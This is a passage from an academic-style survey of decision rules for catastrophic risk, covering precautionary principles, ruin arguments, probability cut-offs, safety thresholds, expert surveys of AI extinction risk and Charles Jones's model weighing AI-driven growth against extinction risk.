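This equivalence can fail when different acts have different worst distributions. Suppose the chance that the technology is needed also lies between 0.1% and 10%, and that prohibiting it when it is needed would cause a loss of 200. The worst expected value of Stop becomes −20. Safeguards now beats Stop in both the best and the worst case, so Stop is not chosen at any α.

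Farber applies the rule to climate change with an α of only 1%. His best case is a $1 trillion benefit from warming, and his worst is the destruction of the world economy, which he counts as a $1 quadrillion loss. Doing nothing then has a weighted cost of about $9 trillion, so even an optimist should pay a great deal for protection. But he takes the worst case from Nordhaus, whose estimate is $10 quadrillion (10^16 dollars). With that figure the cost is $99 trillion, more than a year and a half of world output in 2008.

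The correction strengthens his conclusion about climate change, but it also shows how much the result depends on the chosen worst case. Farber suggests cutting off a fat tail at some plausible worst case and giving that case a heavy weight to make up for the outcomes left out. This gives a finite answer, but when the loss is unlimited, the cut-off is as hard to justify as Weitzman's floor.

For nanotechnology, where the possible benefits are also very large, Farber recommends safety research and limits on public exposure, but no halt to development. He also suggests that the White House budget office could set a standard α for all agencies. A shared α would not guarantee equal caution, because the result also depends on the range of probabilities. With α at 20%, the regulator's range of 0.1% to 10% is equivalent to p = 2.1%, which favours Safeguards. If an analyst raises the upper end to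 50%, the equivalent p is 10.1%, which favours Stop, even if almost all the evidence points to low values.

### Peterson's impossibility proofs

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that any precise precautionary principle conflicts with other reasonable norms of choice. His first proof, as Stewart presents it, has four premises:

- *Precaution*: if one act is more likely than another to cause a catastrophe, it is worse, and if both are equally likely to cause one, they are equally good.
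- *Covariance*: other things being equal, an act is better if its bad outcomes are less likely.
- *Dominance*: the ranking of acts respects a dominance condition.
- *Ordering*: the decision maker can rank all acts consistently from best to worst.

Suppose one act has a 9% chance of killing 100 million people and a 1% chance of killing one million. A second act has these chances reversed. Both have a 10% chance of catastrophe, so they are equally good according to the first premise. But the second is better according to covariance, because it is less likely to kill 100 million. Stewart proves that these two premises contradict each other even without assuming dominance or ordering.

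This proof refutes only a very crude rule, which treats all catastrophes alike. The rule's supporters can avoid the refutation by dropping the claim that acts with equal chances of catastrophe are equally good.

Peterson's second proof keeps dominance and ordering but uses a weaker precautionary premise. Under this premise, one act is worse than another if it is *sufficiently* more likely to cause a catastrophe, provided that the two catastrophes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely. The proof also replaces covariance with an *Archimedean condition*, under which a better chance of good outcomes can make up for some increase in the chance of catastrophe.

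For example, two policies could each lead to a great success, a modest success or the same catastrophe. The first has a 1% chance of catastrophe and almost always leads to modest success. The second has a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of great success. If a difference of four percentage points makes catastrophe sufficiently more likely, the precautionary premise rules out the second policy, however valuable great success is. The Archimedean condition allows some increase in the chance of catastrophe in exchange for a better chance of great success.

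In *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?*, Boyer (2017) rejects the Archimedean condition because the condition assumes that people can compare catastrophes with ordinary benefits. Steel doubts that anyone could say, except arbitrarily, how large an increase in risk would exactly offset a given benefit.

Stewart rebuilds the proof to avoid both objections. He drops the complete ranking and assumes only that the decision maker can say which acts in a given set are acceptable. Two acts can then both be acceptable because they are equally good or because they cannot be compared. He also allows for events whose probabilities cannot be compared. Instead of exact offsetting, he assumes only that in at least one pair of acts with the same possible outcomes, the act with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe is acceptable. The precautionary premise rules out any such pair, so the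 contradiction remains.

Supporters of a precautionary rule cannot avoid the new proof's conclusion by claiming that some values are incomparable, but the proof's two premises contradict each other almost directly. The proof shows what supporters must give up, and they may be willing to give it up. Refusing every such trade is easier to defend for human extinction than for a disaster just above the damage threshold.

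*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2019) points out that unless a precautionary rule exempts small risks in some way, any increase in catastrophic risk, however tiny, could outweigh any benefit. The paper considers two kinds of exemption and proves that each violates a different condition for choosing well between risky policies.

Stewart suggests applying precaution only after expected utility has narrowed the options. The decision maker first keeps every act that is best under at least one credible distribution, a test developed by Isaac Levi, and then applies maxmin expected utility to the acts that remain. In the base case all three acts pass the test, so the regulator again chooses Stop. The rule is meant to allow for precaution, but in the flood example it makes the city discard the only safe option, the flexible design, because that design is never best. Both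 remaining designs could lose 5.

### Sunstein's narrower principle

Sunstein rejects maximin as a general rule because following it can be far too expensive. He imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards with unknown chances of catastrophe, and as many hazards that would be very bad but not catastrophic, some of which have a 90% chance of occurring. The society can remove any hazard, but at a high cost. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first group and have nothing left to prevent harms that are very likely to happen.

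He also worries about losing what he calls miracles. Eliminating the worst cases of artificial intelligence, for example, would mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He adds that earlier writers applied maximin to genetically modified crops and nuclear power, and that these examples now look badly dated.

Sunstein defends maximin against the common objection that it requires infinite aversion to risk. Phillips-Robins makes this objection using the example of a drug that would save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a major hidden defect. Maximin would reject the drug, which seems absurd. Sunstein replies that such examples involve a known probability, while maximin is meant for cases where the probability is unknown. He concedes that the objection has force when people know that the probability is within a very low range.

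For catastrophes, Sunstein has proposed a narrower form of the precautionary principle, the *Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. Farber describes three increasingly strict versions. The mildest requires regulators to consider even very unlikely catastrophes. The next adds a margin of safety, like an insurance policy, and the size of the margin depends on its cost. Under the strictest, regulators try to eliminate the worst case. Sunstein thinks this makes most sense when the worst case is much worse than the alternatives and avoiding it does not sacrifice very much.

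The regulator can apply this test to the table without using p, but needs at least a rough idea of p to choose between Safeguards and Stop. Choosing Safeguards over Proceed gives up 3 to avoid a further loss of 900, which looks worthwhile. Choosing Stop over Safeguards gives up 7 to avoid a loss of 100, which is worthwhile only if p is above 6.5%. Phillips-Robins makes a similar point about rules that apply only to plausible threats, since a regulator needs probabilities to decide which threats are plausible.

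Sunstein accepts that no simple rule settles the hardest cases. When the chance of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be imprudent, he considers strong protection reasonable, even if it sometimes proves excessive.

### The ruin argument

A risk that seems acceptable once can become unacceptable when people take it repeatedly. Nassim Taleb and four co-authors made this point central to their 2014 paper on the precautionary principle and genetically modified crops. They reserve the principle for *ruin*, meaning irreversible harm on a global scale. If each new technology independently has a 0.1% chance of causing ruin, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving 100 of them, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000, and a one-in-22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. Taleb and his co-authors reject ordinary cost-benefit analysis for such risks because later gains can't make up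 for ruin.

They also argue, in a passage that Sunstein quotes, that models of complex systems include only what scientists can observe, so a lack of visible harm does not rule out hidden dangers. Weitzman, by contrast, argued from natural selection that there was reason to expect only limited damage from modified crops.

The arithmetic is correct, but ruin becomes nearly certain only if the risks do not shrink fast enough. If the first technology has a 1% chance of causing ruin and each later one has half the risk of the one before it, the total chance never exceeds 2%, however many technologies follow.

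The argument must also include the risk of ruin without the technology. Phillips-Robins notes that artificial intelligence might cure humanity's worst diseases or destroy humanity. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.2% chance of ruin each decade, and a new technology would halve that chance but add a one-off 0.5% risk of its own. After about five decades, a society that banned the technology would have faced a greater total risk than one that accepted it.

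Ruin can also be a finite loss. If a society expects to gain 10 from each of 100 future technologies, it loses 1,000 if it is ruined today, the same as L in the base case, and expected utility can include that loss. The ruin argument is more convincing as a reason to limit the total risk from many decisions than to forbid every risk. For example, to have a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 technologies, a society must keep the average risk from each at about 0.01%, a tenth of the lowest probability in the regulator's range.

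## Threshold rules: catastrophe first, or small probabilities ignored

A *lexical threshold* is a limit on catastrophic risk that an act must meet before any other benefit counts. One example is a cap on the risk of ruin from each new technology. A *de minimis cut-off* has the opposite effect, because it excludes from consideration every outcome whose probability is below some level, however bad that outcome would be.

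### Safety first

In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed that investors choose the portfolio with the smallest chance of falling below a disaster level. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) places this *safety-first* rule in a long tradition of prioritizing the avoidance of ruin over returns. On its own, the rule often produces ties. If disaster means losing 500 or more and L is 1,000, Safeguards and Stop both have no chance of disaster, so the rule gives the regulator no way to choose between them.

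A *chance constraint* breaks such ties by looking for the best expected result among the acts that are safe enough. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, illustrated the method with an industrial planning problem. It grew out of work on scheduling heating oil for Standard Oil of New Jersey. For the regulator, the rule could be:

maximise the expected payoff, subject to P(loss of 500 or more) ≤ 1%.

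This amounts to a limit on value at risk. The regulator knows only a range for p, so suppose it tests the constraint at the highest value, 10%, and then maximises expected value at p = 1%. Proceed fails the test if L is at least 500, and Safeguards fails if L is at least 5,000.

| L | Loss under Safeguards | Expected value of Safeguards at p = 1% | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 5.93 | Safeguards |
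| 4,900 | 490 | 2.03 | Safeguards |
| 5,000 | 500 | 1.93 | Stop |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | −3.07 | Stop |

The constraint makes no difference at L = 1,000 or L = 10,000, because expected value at p = 1% already favours the same acts. It changes the choice only when L is between 5,000 and 6,930. If the regulator's best estimate of p were 0.1%, the constraint would force it to give up Proceed at L = 500 instead of about 3,300, and Safeguards at 5,000 instead of about 70,000. Such a constraint therefore matters most when the best estimate is far below the highest credible probability.

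### Priority and the continuity axiom

Expected utility theory rests on a few axioms about preferences, which *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) sets out. One of them, *continuity*, requires that, for any three options ranked from best to worst, a gamble between the best and the worst be better than the middle option if the chance of the worst is small enough.

Suppose the possible outcomes are a gain of 10, a payoff of zero and a catastrophe. Someone who gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority would rather have zero for certain than a gamble that yields 10 but carries any chance of catastrophe, even one in 10^100. This preference violates continuity, so no finite number can represent how bad the catastrophe is. Anyone who gave the same priority to avoiding their own death could never cross a road to collect a prize. In practice, two acts almost never carry exactly the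 same risk, so ordinary benefits would hardly ever affect a decision.

A limit above zero on the probability of catastrophe lets ordinary benefits count again, but it still violates continuity. If the limit is 1%, an act with a large gain and exactly a 1% chance of catastrophe is acceptable, but any higher chance makes it unacceptable, however large the gain.

Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, notes that a fixed limit also contradicts the *independence* axiom, under which combining two options with the same third option should not reverse their ranking. Suppose an act has a 1.5% chance of catastrophe, so the regulator ranks it below Stop. If the regulator tosses a coin and goes ahead only on heads, the chance falls to 0.75%. If the gain is large enough, the regulator now prefers the coin toss to Stop, even though heads commits it to the act it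 rejected.

Some theorists accept these drawbacks. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give shutdown instructions lexical priority over an AI system's other tasks, on the grounds that no benefit from finishing a task should outweigh the instruction.

### Problems at the limit

The table shows a sudden change at L = 5,000. A loss of 499.9 under Safeguards is acceptable, but a loss of 500 makes the regulator give up an expected gain of 1.93. Like value at risk, the constraint ignores how far a loss exceeds the threshold. Once an act meets the limit, reducing its risk further matters only if it raises expected value, which the threshold was supposed to override.

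Sometimes no act meets the limit. In an example of Arzac's with two risky assets, every portfolio has at least a 35% chance of ruin, so an investor who insists on a lower chance has no acceptable portfolio. The regulator could face the same problem. Suppose L is 10,000 and there is up to a 5% chance that the technology is needed, in which case Stop loses 600. Proceed and Safeguards each have up to a 10% chance of a loss above 500, and Stop has up to a 5% chance. The regulator could fall back on Roy's rule and choose Stop because 5% is the smallest of these chances, but the rule would still choose Stop if it could lose a trillion instead of 600.

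Arzac proposes replacing the fixed limit with a fixed penalty for ruin. An investor then maximises expected wealth minus the penalty times the chance of ruin, which is compatible with expected utility. If the regulator adds a penalty of 100 to any loss of 500 or more, the value of Safeguards at L = 5,000 and p = 1% falls from 1.93 to 0.93, so it remains the best act. With a penalty above 193, the regulator would choose Stop. The jump at 500 remains, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

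Another remedy takes account of how bad the tail is. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) uses the *buffered probability*, which is the probability of the worst tail whose average loss equals the disaster level. For Proceed at p = 1% and L = 1,000, the worst 2% of outcomes have an average loss of 500, the disaster level, so the buffered probability is 2%. At L = 10,000 it is about 20%, although the chance of disaster is still 1%. With no limit on L, it reaches 100% at any positive p, and the regulator must choose Stop, as under expected value.

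### The safe minimum standard

The economist S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup applied a threshold to natural resources. In *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, Bishop and Scott describe a *critical zone* in which a species has so few members or so little habitat left that any further decline risks extinction. The *safe minimum standard* is to keep the species out of this zone.

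Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, gives the example of the California condor. Only about 50 birds were left, and their last major nesting area looked promising for oil and gas. Drilling there would almost certainly have wiped them out. Economists could estimate the cost of leaving the oil in the ground, but not what the condor might be worth to later scientists, just as nobody could have foreseen that an obscure fungus would yield penicillin. The standard allows a decision without a probability or a value for such discoveries.

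Most supporters do not treat the standard as absolute. In *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, Bishop (1978) would avoid extinction unless the social costs were unacceptably large, and regards the acceptable cost as a question of fairness between generations. Bishop and Scott call the standard a "soft constraint" that helps show the cost of sparing future generations the uncertainty. They cite Randall and Farmer, who would require a thorough review before anyone relaxed the standard.

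The cost condition makes the standard workable, but someone has to decide what cost is too high. Suppose the regulator refuses to give up more than 5 in the safe state. It can then choose Safeguards, which costs 3, but not Stop, which costs 10. The limit rules out Stop even if L is a trillion and Safeguards would lose 100 billion in a catastrophe. The regulator can set a sensible limit only if it has some idea of how much protection the spending provides.

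The original justification for the safe minimum standard also turned out to be weak. Economists had defended it as the choice with the smallest worst-case loss, which is maximin applied to losses. Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, showed that two equally plausible models of the problem give opposite answers under this rule.

Suppose that saving a rare plant costs 5 and that an incurable disease would cost 100. If the plant is known to cure a disease that may or may not appear, the largest loss is 5 if people save the plant and 100 if they do not, so maximin favours saving it. But if the disease already exists and the plant may or may not contain a cure, the largest loss is 105 if people save the plant and 100 if they do not, so maximin favours letting it die out. Minimax regret favours saving the plant in both cases, because the largest regret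 is 5 if people save it and 95 if they do not. Regret therefore provides a better basis for the standard, at least in this example.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The case for a cut-off starts from the fact that unbounded utility leads to fanaticism. Daniel Bernoulli's cousin Nicolaus responded to the St Petersburg game by suggesting that very small probabilities be treated as zero. Among recent philosophers, Bradley Monton thinks people ought to do this, while Nicholas Smith thinks only that it is permissible.

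Proponents have chosen very different cut-offs, which Kosonen lists.

| Proponent | Cut-off | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference in the daily chance of death between men aged 47 and 37 |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row |

Monton considers the right cut-off subjective. He bases his own on the roughly $50 he would pay to play the St Petersburg game, in which each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value.

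All three cut-offs are below 0.1%, so none would let the regulator ignore the danger. Suppose the regulator uses a cut-off of 1% and believes that p is 0.5%. The regulator then ignores the dangerous state and chooses Proceed for any L, although Safeguards would have had the best expected value at L = 1,000. If L is a million, the regulator chooses Proceed at p = 0.99%, with an expected loss of almost 9,900, and Stop at p = 1%.

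Monton's main argument is that people live only once, so someone who keeps choosing long shots will probably have a worse life, even if each gamble has a high expected value. This is reasonable for one person's gambles on unlikely gains, but much weaker for a regulator, because the risks a regulator ignores accumulate over many technologies, as in the ruin argument.

Ignoring small probabilities also causes a problem when many people each make a small contribution. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* discusses an example from Chappell in which an asteroid is about to end life on Earth. A billion people could each launch a missile that has a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping it. If everyone ignores probabilities below one in 100 million, nobody launches. Yet if the chances are independent, a billion launches would have a 63% chance of success.

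### Splitting a danger into small parts

The result of applying a cut-off also depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Suppose the technology has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. If the regulator lists this danger as one state, its probability is above the 1% cut-off, and Safeguards has the highest expected value. If the regulator instead lists four separate causes with a 0.5% chance each, all four fall below the cut-off and are ignored, so the regulator chooses Proceed. A developer could therefore make its technology look safer by listing what might go wrong in more detail.

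Kosonen considers grouping outcomes that are equally good or bad. The four causes then count as one 2% chance of losing 1,000. But if the losses are 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003, they are separate outcomes again, and the cut-off removes all four. In an extreme case, a dart could land anywhere on a board, with a different prize at every point. Each prize has a probability of zero, so a cut-off would remove every possible result.

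Lexical limits have a similar weakness. A project with a 2% chance of catastrophe fails a 1% limit, but a developer could divide it into four stages, each with a chance of about 0.5%, and seek approval for them one at a time.

Simple cut-offs can even favour an act that is never better than another. Kosonen gives an example with a 3% cut-off:

| Probability of state | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
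| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B dominates A. But the chance of $100 is 1% under A and 2% under B, so both fall below the cut-off. Removing that prize and rescaling the other probabilities makes A worth $5.05 and B worth $5.00, so the rule ranks A above B. This happens because B replaces a 1% chance of a smaller prize, which the rule counts, with a 1% chance of $100, which it ignores.

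### Tail discounting

*Tail discounting* avoids these problems by ordering an act's outcomes from worst to best, removing a fixed share of probability from each end, and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one. If two acts tie, the one with the higher ordinary expected utility wins. In Kosonen's example, removing 3% from each end makes A and B both worth about $5.11, so B wins on the tie-break.

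With a 1% cut-off, the regulator can no longer exclude a 2% danger from the calculation by dividing it into four causes. The disasters are all among the worst outcomes, so removing the worst 1% still leaves a 1% chance of disaster. At L = 1,000, Proceed is then worth −0.3 and Safeguards 5.9.

Tail discounting also gives finite answers when the mean loss is infinite. Suppose p is 10% and L is 100 times a draw from the simple power law with an index of 1. The expected loss is then infinite, so maximizing expected value requires Stop. Ignoring the worst 1% of all outcomes excludes the worst tenth of disasters and leaves values of L up to 1,000.

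| Share removed from each end | Largest L that still counts | Value of Safeguards | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 4.0 | Safeguards |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1.7 | Safeguards |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | −0.6 | Stop |

The cut-off therefore works much like ignoring all losses above a chosen size. The regulator chooses a probability instead, but that choice is just as hard to defend.

Whether an outcome counts depends on its place in the ranking from best to worst, as well as its probability. Human extinction could have a tiny probability and still count if even worse outcomes were probable enough to fill the discarded tail.

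### Paying to avoid a better choice

Tail discounting violates the independence axiom, and Kosonen shows how someone could exploit this. Suppose a person holds a ticket with a 98% chance of paying $1. Otherwise, it leads to a coin toss between winning $1 and losing $1 million. Before the toss, the holder may swap it for a certain $0, as any sensible person would.

With a 1% cut-off, however, the person would rather not have the option to swap. Without the swap, the total chance of losing $1 million is 1%, so tail discounting removes it and values the ticket at $1. With the swap, there is a 2% chance of getting nothing. Tail discounting removes only half of that, so the ticket is worth about $0.99. The person will therefore pay a small fee now to make the swap impossible, even though they could keep the same ticket without paying by refusing the swap later.

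In a similar example, the regulator can run a free safety test that has a 2% chance of a bad result. After a bad result the chance of danger is 50%, and after a good result there is no danger. If the regulator chooses Proceed without testing, tail discounting ignores the 1% chance of disaster, so Proceed is worth 10. Testing and then stopping after a bad result is worth only 9.9. A regulator that uses tail discounting would therefore refuse the free test, however large L is.

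A defender could propose that the person make a plan to refuse both the fee and the later swap, and stick to it. But this means going through with an even chance of losing $1 million for the sake of $1. Kosonen considers that unreasonable even for someone who values keeping to a plan, especially since the loss could be arbitrarily large. This seems decisive against using tail discounting for catastrophes, where advance warnings are among the most valuable things a regulator can have.

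### Rounding down because the evidence is vague

Rethink Priorities offers a different justification for ignoring small probabilities. It separates known chances, such as those in a fair lottery, from estimates that mainly reflect ignorance about how the world works. The case for rounding down is strongest for these estimates, because evidence has limited resolution. With a ruler marked only in centimetres, we cannot distinguish a board of 10.4 cm from one of 10.6 cm. Similarly, we may not be able to distinguish a probability of one in a billion from zero with the available evidence.

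Monton makes a similar argument about a stranger who promises a vast reward in return for your wallet. You might put the chance that the stranger is honest at one in a billion. But perhaps someone else will offer twice as much if you refuse. To maximise expected value, you would have to compare two tiny probabilities about which you know almost nothing, so Monton would ignore both.

This gives a less arbitrary reason for a cut-off, since it depends on the quality of the evidence, and it explains why the cut-off may differ between decisions. But vague evidence does not favour zero over other probabilities that fit it equally well. The regulator cannot distinguish 0.1% from 10%, and it would be odd to conclude from this that the regulator may treat the danger as impossible.

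Rethink Priorities recognises this problem in a version of the asteroid example where the chance that a missile works is between zero and one in 900 million. It suggests choosing a value from this range partly by comparing how bad each error would be. Wasting a missile is much less serious than failing to stop the asteroid, so people should use a higher value. Rounding down is more reasonable when errors in either direction could be equally serious, for example if terrorists might steal the missile and use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth.

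That reply is sensible, but it removes the main attraction of a cut-off, which was to ignore remote outcomes without considering their size. If wrongly ignoring an outcome could lead to an unlimited loss and wrongly including it could not, comparing the two errors will always favour including it.

### When the probability is unknown

Both kinds of threshold require a probability to compare with the limit, but the regulator has a range, 0.1% to 10%, that includes values on both sides of 1%. At L = 1,000, a 1% lexical limit allows Proceed if the probability is taken as 0.1% and excludes it at 10%. With a 1% de minimis cut-off, the regulator ignores the danger at 0.1% and counts it at 10%.

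A cautious regulator could use the highest credible probability for both purposes. It would then ignore a danger only if every credible estimate were below the cut-off. This policy is easy to defend, but it makes small cut-offs almost useless for new technologies, which lack the long safety record needed to rule out higher estimates.

Engineers can calculate smaller probabilities by combining the failure rates of individual parts, but the calculation may be wrong. Suppose a calculation gives a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but one in 1,000 such calculations contains a serious error, and the true chance in those cases is 1%. The overall chance is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure.

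### Limits in nuclear and industrial safety

Safety regulators have nevertheless used numerical limits for decades. Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines an upper and a lower limit. It generally regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. It considers a risk below 1 in 1 million broadly acceptable. Between these levels, companies must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This middle band allows trade-offs that a single limit rules out.

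The regulators chose these numbers largely by comparing them with risks people already faced. The British limit for workers reflects the risks in the most dangerous ordinary occupations. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that nuclear plants should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living nearby, with a similar goal for cancer. Dutch policy started from the yearly death rate of children aged 10 to 14, about 1 in 10,000, and allowed a hazardous site to add 1% of that, or 1 in a million.

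Accidents that kill many people at once required separate limits. The British regulator proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. It based this on the risks society had accepted around industrial sites at Canvey Island in Essex. A Dutch guideline for industrial sites set the yearly limit for accidents with at least N deaths at 1 in 1,000N². This gives 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths and 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, so an accident ten times as large must be 100 times less likely.

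Regulators can also do without a fixed limit. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) compares technologies by their expected social cost, which is the cost of operation without a catastrophe plus the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by a catastrophe premium. Like Arzac's penalty, this lets a large benefit justify a slightly higher risk, but someone has to set the premium.

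None of these limits was designed for the death of everyone alive, and extending them that far gives very different answers. For eight billion deaths, the Dutch formula would allow a yearly chance of about 1 in 6 × 10^22. Extending the British limit for 50 deaths by keeping the expected number of deaths the same would allow about 1 in 800 billion, a chance about 80 billion times higher. No society has a record of accepted extinction risks that could help to choose between the two.

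## Expected-utility models of AI extinction risk

Economists have tried to use the value people place on income and on their own lives to calculate an acceptable level of extinction risk. They weigh what people would gain from advanced AI against the chance that it kills everyone. Some models give the highest risk worth taking, and others give the best amount to spend on reducing the risk. Using either result requires an estimate of the risk.

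### Estimates of the risk

A much-quoted estimate comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. The median answer to a similar question among the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk was about 50%, though people who attend such events probably worry more than most.

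The Forecasting Research Institute asks about more precise events. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them specialists in particular risks and others *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting competitions. Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026 for two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and with rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

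Both projects asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Group | Median probability by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% |
| Specialists, 2022 | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | 10% |

The gap between forecasters and specialists is wider for more extreme outcomes. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median specialist about 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

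In the 2026 LEAP survey, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while the experts gave 62%.

Estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. LEAP experts gave a 1% chance by 2030, even with rapid progress, but their definition required more than 800 million deaths.

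Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety research. His respondents fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Survey answers also depend on how researchers ask. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed thousands of open-ended answers and found that extinction was not the main worry.

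### Can such estimates guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways to estimate a probability, which resemble Knight's. Insurers use past frequencies, but AI extinction has no past cases and no close parallel. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from a physical theory, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as feelings expressed as numbers. They argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on estimates that reasonable people can reject, and they favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

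A good forecasting record does not solve this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate, though they had disagreed widely about extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that another group of forecasters mostly predicted AI's 2025 progress on research benchmarks well. Three quarters of that group gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from human-level AI.

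Extinction forecasts are almost impossible to test. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 0.38% chance per century and another gives it 3%. Even after 110 centuries without extinction, the evidence would favour the first forecaster by less than 20 to 1.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defends the use of subjective estimates. It accepts that nobody has an objective probability, and that experts often leave out a time frame or mean different things by "doom". But it argues that policymakers should take it into account when well-informed people, including AI developers, assign substantial probabilities to catastrophe. Narayanan co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), so he evidently does not object to all expert forecasts. Many of that panel's questions concern the next few years, so the answers can be checked against what happens.

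Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey median of 5% is not a measurement. However, a policymaker may only need to know whether the risk is above or below some cut-off. If every credible estimate is on the same side of it, the differences between them do not affect the decision.

### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), the economist Charles Jones proposed a way to calculate such a cut-off. The paper assumes that each year of using AI raises consumption by a share g but carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of exp(gT), and the chance of having survived is exp(−δT). For simplicity, the paper also assumes that all the growth and risk happen at once and that survivors keep their new level of consumption forever.

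One more year of AI brings a gain of g · u′(c) · c and an expected loss of δ · u(c). People should therefore stop when

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / [u′(c) · c].

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today. Population size and the discount rate do not affect the answer, because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

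If AI raises consumption by 10% a year (g) and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction (δ), people should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on relative risk aversion, η. When η is 1, the value of a year of life, v, equals 6 + ln c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years of AI use, with a 33% cumulative risk of extinction. When η is 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption has grown by 57%.

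The next table gives Jones's results for yearly risks of 1% and 2%, and adds two other levels from his formula.

| Yearly risk δ | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% total risk | 11 years, 5% | 5.7 years, 3% |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4% | 2.4 years, 2% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years, 10% | 0.9 years, 1.4% | 0.5 years, 0.7% |
| 2% | Stop at once | Stop at once | Stop at once |

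At δ = 2%, the ratio g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should stop immediately whatever the value of η. The threshold is δ = 1.67%, where the ratio is 6. Jones calls his values for δ "completely made up", and no survey could reliably distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2%.

When η is 1, a safer technology can lead people to accept more total risk because they use it for much longer. Their total risk rises towards 63% as the yearly risk approaches zero.

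People with different incomes should also disagree about AI. When η is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own annual consumption, so they should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average should accept no more than about 0.8% for the same growth.

### Why the loss is finite and the gain is limited

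Jones sets the utility of death at zero, so in an extinction people lose only the utility they would otherwise have had. With η = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 at today's consumption. The model therefore avoids the infinite loss in Weitzman's dismal theorem.

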